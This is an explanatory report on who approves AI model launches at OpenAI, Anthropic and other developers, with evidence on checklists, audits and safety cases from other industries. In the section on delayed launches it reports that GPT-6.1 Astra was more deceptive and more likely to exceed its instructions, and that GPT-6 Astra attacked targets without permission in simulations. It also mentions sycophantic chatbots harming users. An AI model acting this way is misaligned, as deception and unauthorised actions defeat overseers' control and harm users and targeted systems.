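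In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian and European law. The framework bars a launch while the remaining risk is too high, and requires a written justification for any risk the company accepts. It makes two companies responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in Europe, but no individual. It covers hacking, weapons, loss of control and manipulation. Its examples of manipulation are mostly political, such as election interference, so a chatbot that deepens one user's despair falls largely outside it.

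### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. That October, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had to remain part of the nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the launch. This is its most valuable power because it lets the committee act on dangers that have no written threshold, as was the case with sycophancy. On safety questions, the company's directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission,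 not shareholders' profits.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the attorney general that contract and warn him before making any material change to the committee's authority. Senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter.

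A committee that can only halt releases has less power than one that must approve them, because if it fails to meet in time, the launch goes ahead instead of waiting for a decision. The memorandum mentions both powers but does not make clear whether every major launch needs recorded approval.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Altman left the committee in 2024, but its other three members also sat on the company's board when Fortune (2025) interviewed Kolter, so they could block a launch while also overseeing the company that would lose revenue as a result. The attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board, but that person need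 not join the committee.

Critics of the restructuring disagreed about how much the conditions achieved. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Someone also has to enforce the conditions. Disputes over California's conditions go to a San Francisco court, but the state's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on other laws.

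### Anthropic's officer and trust

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and whether any launch that depends on it can proceed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these reports appear every three to six months rather than with each new model. A much more capable model needs its own published analysis, and the officer also approves relevant launches.

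Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. If both must approve a launch, as the wording suggests, the officer has a veto. But the policy doesn't specify who supervises the officer or who can dismiss them, and the veto means little if the chief executive can replace whoever uses it. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder is harder to remove than a hired compliance manager, but also owns much more of the company and so may gain more from a launch.

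The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic who can choose a majority of its directors. Normally the trust and the board see a Risk Report only after the executives have approved it. Both must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger its rivals already create. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to order an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and may finish after the company has acted.

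The trust therefore cannot veto an ordinary launch. It could choose directors who would replace the chief executive, but that would take far longer than a launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

### Four companies with less to say

Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, the staff who assess a model have to argue in writing that they have reduced its risk to medium or low and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, then decide whether to approve the model. Microsoft promises to pause development if it finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough.

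Google DeepMind relies on internal councils, including one for responsibility and safety and another for artificial general intelligence. Meta's leadership team can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The members of these bodies are the companies' own senior staff, whose careers depend on the managers who want products to ship.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, does not name an approver, but it sets some numerical limits. Before release, for example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in a test set. A limit like this is easy to check, but somebody still has to choose the questions and decide what to do when a model narrowly fails. A board would also struggle to overrule the chief executive at xAI or Meta, because Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg control most of the votes in their companies.

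### Launches that companies delayed or cancelled

OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest recent example of a safety policy affecting a release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company expanded its testing and paused work that did not meet stricter security rules. For two weeks, it also stopped one kind of training on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

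Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns, and that its framework had committed it to do so at the critical level. The policy was probably not the only reason for the pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack specifically, but in its announcement it listed the attack as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. It first gave access to a limited set of organisations and planned to admit paying customers within days, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

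On September 28 OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions. The decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Because OpenAI risked losing customers, the decision is a more convincing sign of restraint than a policy document.

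It is less clear who made the decision. Jackson credits the company without naming a person or committee. Kolter told Fortune in 2025 that his committee could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders cannot tell whether a committee that never refuses a launch is approving everything or whether managers are fixing every problem before it meets.

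A cancelled launch also does not show that earlier approvals were sound. On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which had already been released, attacked targets without permission in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-6.1 but that governments should make such decisions, since the company's rivals may be less careful.

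Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's executives used their own judgement in both cases, so the approval process depended on how careful they were.

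### Approvals that were missing

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used an early GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but confirmed his account about a week later.

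The test was small, but OpenAI's directors did not learn of it through the proper channels. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, that an employee told one director about it in a hallway after a board meeting that lasted about six hours. According to Hagey, neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned the breach during the meeting.

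Hagey also reports that Altman told the board that winter that the joint safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions, and that this had made it almost impossible for directors to know how well those processes were working.

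OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, replied that the company was disappointed Toner kept revisiting the issue. He pointed to an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the old board had not fired Altman in November 2023 over product safety or the pace of development. That finding does not rule out false reports about safety approvals, which could give a board reason to distrust a chief executive and fire him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check what it found about the approvals.

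Toner's request for the paperwork is the most useful part of this history, because a director who accepts an oral report that a model passed review is relying on the person who most wants to launch it. If the safety board had sent its decisions directly to OpenAI's directors, nobody could have misreported them, whether deliberately or by mistake.

### When a rival goes first

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the update, which loosened the company's earlier promise to release nothing above "medium"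 risk.

The argument for such a clause is that one company's caution achieves less once another has been reckless. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a major attack each year, and one unprotected model raises it to 5%. If a second unprotected model would raise it only to 5.2%, the second company's safeguards prevent very little. But if five companies follow the first for this reason, and each adds only 0.2 points, together they raise the chance from 5% to 6%.

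Anthropic's policy changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research.

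Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models capable of automating AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case it will match them. This second promise resembles the strategy in the two-firm example of testing until the other firm rushes, but its condition is harder to meet with more firms, because one secretive competitor would be enough to release Anthropic from it. If each of five rivals independently had a 90% chance of providing the required evidence, all five would do so only 59% of the time.

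Google DeepMind similarly describes its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because society may not be much safer if only one developer adopts them. That is true of some catastrophic risks but not of ordinary product harms. If a competitor's chatbot encourages suicide, OpenAI's safeguards still protect OpenAI's users.

### Who can rewrite the rules?

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny, such as the trust's new power to order reviews, while others reduced access to information. Since July, Anthropic has had to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance. It said some of the material was too sensitive to circulate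 so widely in a growing company.

The timing of a change to safety rules can be more troubling than its content. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring the security measures for that class of model to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that theft by a few employees contributed little to the dangers concerned. In 2024, it had finished a set of tests three days late, then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic itself disclosed the lapse and said the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing (Anthropic, 2026).

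Both explanations are plausible, and a company should be able to correct a bad rule. But if it can relax a rule just before a launch, the rule will not reliably delay that launch. To prevent this, a company could apply any weaker rule only to models it has not yet begun testing, unless the board's safety committee or an outside body agrees to an exception. OpenAI will face the same temptation when it carries out its August 2026 promise to rewrite its framework.

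### What the person who signs needs

An approver first needs to see test results and objections unfiltered by the people whose work is under review. Anthropic shows its full Risk Reports to hundreds of employees, which helps because giving the board a misleading summary is riskier when many people can recognise it as misleading. OpenAI's directors did not have this protection in 2022.

The approver needs enough time as much as information. OpenAI spent 27 days on Astra after its first warning, and about a week on the final tests of GPT-4o. The right period depends on the product, but the company should not announce a launch date or invite anyone to a launch party until the approver has decided. New evidence of a serious danger should restart the review.

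An approver's independence depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss them. Kolter is better placed to act independently than an executive because he has another career and does not sit on the company's board. But he works part-time and relies on OpenAI's staff for evidence. A full-time safety chief knows more but has more to lose. The two therefore work best together, provided that only the board can dismiss the chief and the chief can speak to directors without executives present.

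The approver also needs a power that is practical to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had undisputed legal authority to fire Altman, and did so. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Toner and another director who had voted against him lost their seats. Delaying one model by a month is a much smaller step than firing a popular chief executive, so a safety committee is more likely to take it. Requiring the committee's written approval for every launch makes refusal easier still, because the committee only has to withhold its signature.

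Staff who object need protection too, since they usually see the danger before any director does. OpenAI once threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused, believing this would cost him about $1.7 million. After the terms became public in May 2024, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares and would release former employees from the promise.

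Another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said OpenAI warned him after he sent directors a memo about weak security, and later cited the memo when it fired him. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal and accused him of leaking information, which he disputed. Outsiders have difficulty settling disputes like this, so a good reporting system keeps a dated record and sends reports to some people who do not work for the person accused.

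Anthropic's policy meets much of this standard. Staff can report breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. The recipients must include a board member when the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and updates the board every quarter. But the system covers breaches of the policy, which deals only with catastrophic risks.

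California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents. A product designer who objects that a chatbot is harming suicidal teenagers would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report lawbreaking, and a careless launch may not break any specific law.

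## Do checklists, audits and management systems reduce harm in other industries?

AI companies' risk reports, safety committees and published frameworks are too new for anyone to have measured whether they prevent injuries. But hospitals, factories and armed forces have used checklists, audits and written safety arguments for decades, and researchers have measured deaths, accidents and pollution after their introduction.

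### When is a company only ticking boxes?

A company is box-ticking when it meets the form of a requirement but makes the same decisions it would have made anyway. If a developer has to assess a chatbot's risks before launch, but would have launched on the same day with the same safeguards whatever the assessment found, the assessment is box-ticking, even if every sentence in it is true. Box-ticking therefore differs from lying, and from a sincere precaution that fails, such as a test that delays a launch by a month but misses the fault.

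The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination but left a lot unclear about how to comply. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies. Edelman called these structures symbolic, because they show attention to the law whether or not they change who gets hired. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) cites research showing that some employers gave the new offices no real authority and some managers used formal disciplinary procedures to cover up discrimination.

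Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, studied a sample of federal rulings from the first 35 years after the Act. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the mere existence of a policy as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the policy worked. Employers were much more likely to win when judges reasoned this way, though some of that gap may arise because judges praise the procedures of employers who would have won anyway. AI companies can expect less of this leniency in negligence suits than their directors can in Delaware's oversight cases.

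In the 1990s, Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described a related problem with audits. Auditors can rarely inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its procedures, records and signatures. Staff learn to produce good records, and a hospital can pass its audit while its patients do badly. However, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) argues that audits are not inherently harmful and can add value.

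A committee's record of never refusing anything, as at OpenAI, is ambiguous evidence of box-ticking. Outsiders have stronger evidence if someone independent repeats a company's measurements and consistently gets worse results, or if the company's reported results cluster just inside the legal limit. The best evidence comes from comparing the harm at similar organisations with and without the requirement.

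### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. Staff go through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm who the patient is and which operation to perform, mention allergies and count the sponges.

Alex Haynes and colleagues tested the surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, some rich and some poor, and published the results in 2009. They recorded about 3,700 operations before the hospitals adopted it and about 4,000 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and serious complications from 11% to 7%, the 47% and 36% reductions that *Surgical checklists* reports. But the study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements made at the same time could explain part of the change, as could staff knowing that researchers were watching.

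Ontario began requiring hospitals to report their use of a surgical checklist in 2010. In a 2014 study, David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The hospitals said they used the checklist in nearly every operation, but the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

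Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on patient safety, thought the most likely explanation for the Ontario result was that many surgical teams were not really using the checklist. A nurse can fill in the form alone while the surgeon gets on with the operation. The research team had also helped the hospitals in the 2009 study introduce the checklist, but most Ontario hospitals had no such help. Even before the checklist, Ontario's patients were less than half as likely to die as those in the 2009 study, so there were fewer deaths to prevent.

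The Ontario result also does not rule out a worthwhile benefit from checklists. Its margin of error excludes a halving of deaths but not a fall of about a fifth, which would save one life in every 700 operations and easily justify the few minutes of conversation a checklist takes.

Later studies have had mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which deaths did not fall but infections after bowel surgery dropped from 24.1% to 11.5%. In Scotland, deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% with no similar improvement among other patients, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. However, the Scottish checklist was part of a wider safety programme, so the whole fall can't be attributed to it. Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist in random order across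 departments of two Norwegian hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist probably helps when a surgical team stops and talks, but a government can't tell whether that happened by counting completed forms.

### Inspectors who arrive at random

Safety inspectors often visit workplaces that have had accidents or complaints, so simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces could make inspections appear to cause injuries. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even comparisons that adjust for such differences can be highly inaccurate.

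California's safety agency inspects some randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. Injuries fell by about 9.5% after an inspection, and their cost fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

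The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, so inspected firms might have recorded fewer injuries only because they discouraged staff from claiming. But staff are more likely to keep quiet about a cut finger than a broken back, so discouraging claims would have raised the average cost of those that remained. The two figures imply that the average cost fell by about 18%, so the improvement in safety was probably real.

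The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the research, rates the evidence as only moderate. The researchers lacked the list from which the agency drew its random sample, so they had to find matching firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms they visited. Still, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. The study covers small and medium-sized single-site firms, and a large company might respond differently.

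### Auditors the polluter doesn't pay

Since 1996, many of the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and barely read them.

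For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these arrangements at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

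Under the old arrangements, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new arrangements cut the share of false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors. An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that the plants also polluted less. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, presumably because the regulator punished them most severely and could now identify them.

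The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the plants received all of them together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another, since a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if plants chose their own. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Roughly three in ten plants in the study filed no audit report in a given year.

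### Plans that factories write for themselves

Regulators often know too little about a factory to tell its managers what to change. Under management-based regulation, they require the company to study its own risks and write a plan, but let it choose the goals and methods. California's SB 53 takes much the same approach to large AI developers.

In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that required manufacturing plants to plan how they would manage toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007) used records from about 31,000 plants to compare those under such laws with those elsewhere. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution in the first place. This is good evidence that a planning requirement can change behaviour even when the law sets no target.

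The main weakness of Bennear's evidence is that the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* examines similar programmes and suggests that reported pollution may rise or fall depending on whether regulators can verify it. Some of the improvement Bennear measured could therefore reflect changes in reporting rather than less pollution. Factories also have a financial reason to follow a good plan, because they pay to buy and dispose of the chemicals they waste. AI developers may lack such a reason, because extra testing delays sales.

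Voluntary planning has a worse record. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme requires members to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan and train staff, but it sets no level of safety for them to reach (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. The programme had no outside inspectors or real penalties at the time, and it may have appealed most to companies that wanted a better reputation without doing much to earn it.

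### Training everybody or naming somebody

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, looked at whether assigning responsibility for diversity works better than training. They combined annual staffing reports from 708 American workplaces, covering 1971 to 2002, with a survey of when each workplace adopted various diversity programmes. They measured how the mix of managers changed after each programme began.

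Diversity training had no clear benefit for white women or black men, and the odds that a manager was a black woman fell by about 7%. After a company set up a committee responsible for diversity, the odds rose by 27% for black women, 19% for white women and 12% for black men. Full-time diversity staff also helped all three groups. The changes could still be small in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from 1.4% of managers to an estimated 1.8%.

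Diversity training worked better for white women in companies that had also made somebody responsible for diversity. The researchers suggest that busy managers neglect a goal when nobody in particular is responsible for it, whereas a committee or specialist keeps checking on progress. Outside checks seemed to help too. Employers that signed a government contract became subject to affirmative action rules, which did not increase diversity by itself, but a federal compliance review was followed by gains of about 8% in the odds for white women and black men.

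The study is observational, so a company may have appointed a committee because its leaders had already decided to promote more women. Kalev and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing each workplace with itself over time, looking for changes shortly before a programme began, and repeating the analysis using only companies that eventually adopted the programme. The results held up, but these checks can't rule out every change in leaders' priorities. Hiring is also very different from product safety. The study is useful mainly because it compares the effects of assigning responsibility and of training in the same workplaces, which safety research rarely does.

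### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers have borrowed the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod surveillance aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died.

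The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the document with a Ministry of Defence team, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, found that BAE had presented the work as finished while leaving about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

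Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Someone who already believes this sees an unresolved hazard as unfinished paperwork rather than a reason to ground the aircraft. OpenAI made a similar argument when it pointed to GPT-4o's hundreds of millions of users.

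The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but this did little good. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the ministry accepted BAE's work with little challenge, and quotes the inquiry's complaint that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked "some intelligent questions".

A single disaster does not show how often safety cases fail, because inquiries investigate the fires that happened, not the ones that safety cases prevented. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter, with more input from the people who operate the equipment. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults of the military's safety cases, including obscure language, checks that covered only process, and "prior assumptions of safety".

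### The conditions under which paperwork works

| Practice | Who checked it | How anyone measured the harm | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgical checklist, eight hospitals | Local staff working with researchers | Deaths and complications | Deaths fell by nearly half |
| Surgical checklist, Ontario | The hospitals themselves | Deaths and complications, in a later study | No clear improvement |
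| California safety inspections | Government inspectors | Compensation claims | Injuries fell by about 9.5% |
| Gujarat audits, old system | Auditors whom the plants chose and paid | The auditors' own readings | 29% of readings were false passes |
| Gujarat audits, new system | Assigned auditors, whose readings engineers repeated | Independent readings | About 80% fewer false passes, and less pollution |
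| Required plans for toxic chemicals | Mostly the plants | The plants' own reports | Larger falls in reported releases |
| Nimrod safety case | The ministry and a passive adviser | Nobody did before the fire | The case missed the fatal hazard |

The evidence is strongest for outside verification. In the Gujarat trial, both groups of plants faced the same pollution limits and filed the same forms, so the difference between the groups came from how auditors were chosen and paid and whether anyone repeated their readings. The trial is also the best evidence for having someone other than the client pay the auditor, although it cannot separate the effect of this from that of the repeated readings.

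Unless a regulator measures harm, it can count only documents. Ontario's checklist completion rates were excellent, but only a separate study of patients showed that they were a poor indicator of deaths. Measurement also helps little unless someone acts on it. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and the pollution trial might have ended very differently if the regulator could only send letters.

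The evidence for naming a responsible person is weaker and comes mostly from the diversity study. Research on executives who personally certify their company's accounts is inconclusive, and having people in charge of the Nimrod's safety did not prevent its loss. A named person probably helps most when independent data show whether that person is succeeding, since otherwise the easiest way to do the job is to produce a good report.

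These conditions may not all be necessary, since the toxic-chemical laws seem to have worked without close outside checks. No study has tested all the conditions together, so it is unclear whether meeting them is enough. Surgery, factory work and hiring also differ in many other ways that could explain why some measures worked and others did not.

### Counting the harm from AI

Some AI harms are as easy to count as factory injuries. A regulator can compare self-driving cars' crashes per mile, or check how often a shop's cameras identify the wrong person. An insurer that uses AI to help decide claims could send a random fifth of its refusals to doctors it neither chose nor paid. This would give a much better estimate of the error rate than the reversal figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit.

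Harm from chatbots is rarer and harder to recognise. The 2009 checklist study could detect a halving of deaths with a few thousand patients in each group because 1.5% of patients died before the checklist was introduced. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each month and a new safeguard halves that rate. Researchers would need nearly five million users with the safeguard and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

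The largest chatbots have more than enough users for such a study, and a developer that introduces a safeguard gradually could compare users who have it with users who don't yet. It would be harder to find out who was harmed. A death certificate doesn't mention a chatbot, and the company may never learn that a user has died. Even if it does, somebody has to judge whether the chatbot contributed. Until researchers can reliably identify who was harmed, a developer may end up counting crisis-line referrals instead, as Ontario counted checklists.

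Nobody can measure a fall in catastrophes that have never happened, but an independent team could check whether a developer's safety reports are accurate by repeating a random sample of its tests without warning, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The results would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where auditors and engineers used the same standard methods to measure each pollutant. A model's score on a safety test can depend on how the tester words a question or how many attempts the model gets. The independent team would have to agree on these details with the developer beforehand, without revealing which tests it planned to repeat.

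*Let's Talk* (2019), an article on financial regulation, lists three conditions, taken from Edelman's work, that encourage symbolic compliance, or box-ticking: ambiguous law, unclear measures of success, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the rules for companies. All three are present in AI. Under the EU's AI Act, companies judge whether a risk is "acceptable", few people agree on how to measure a chatbot's harm, and law firms and consultants already sell advice on compliance. Box-ticking is therefore probably a greater danger for AI companies than for surgeons, who can see whether their patients survive.

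Auditors of AI systems also need independent evidence. Power warns in *Auditability in the digital age* that auditing could become one more app attached to the systems it is supposed to check, and so lose that independence. An auditor who sees only the test results and logs supplied by a developer's software can check those records but cannot tell what the software failed to record.

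## Have AI governance frameworks changed what companies do?

AI companies already have several frameworks to follow, and researchers have begun checking whether the companies keep the promises in them. Most of these checks measure what companies publish, because outsiders rarely see much else.

### What the frameworks ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups its advice under four headings. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers what a system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what to do about the results, including whether to launch. NIST leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it doesn't certify companies that follow the framework.

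ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to manage its AI work. The company must assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside auditor can then certify the company. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI work rather than any particular product, so a certified company can still release an unsafe one.

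Frontier safety frameworks are developers' own policies on dangerous models, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Most set out when the company will test its models, who inside and outside the company will oversee the policy, and how the company will update it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some also commit the company to add safeguards or stop if a test produces a specified result.

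A company can satisfy much of NIST's framework and the ISO standard without changing any product, by writing a policy, a list of responsible staff, a register of risks and the minutes of a management review. Testing takes more than paperwork, but a company can choose easy tests. Delaying, changing or cancelling a launch is the only step that is hard to fake, and neither the framework nor the standard specifies which results should lead a company to take it.

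Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, want NIST to ask for evidence that a company engaged with its risks instead of merely complying. They draw on research into nuclear power in Japan, where formal compliance before the Fukushima disaster let people overlook uncomfortable facts. They also propose that companies record how they weighed risks against other aims, and why. Such a record would help an auditor or a court reconstruct a launch decision, provided the company wrote it before the launch.

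### New York's hiring audits

New York City was the first place to require outside audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to choose or promote people unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

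The auditor compares how often the tool advances candidates from each group. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

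*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. The search and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other evidence. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and outsiders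 had no way to check.

One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, chose not to use them for New York jobs. This helped applicants only if the recruiters who read their applications instead were fairer than the tools, and the law does not require audits of recruiters.

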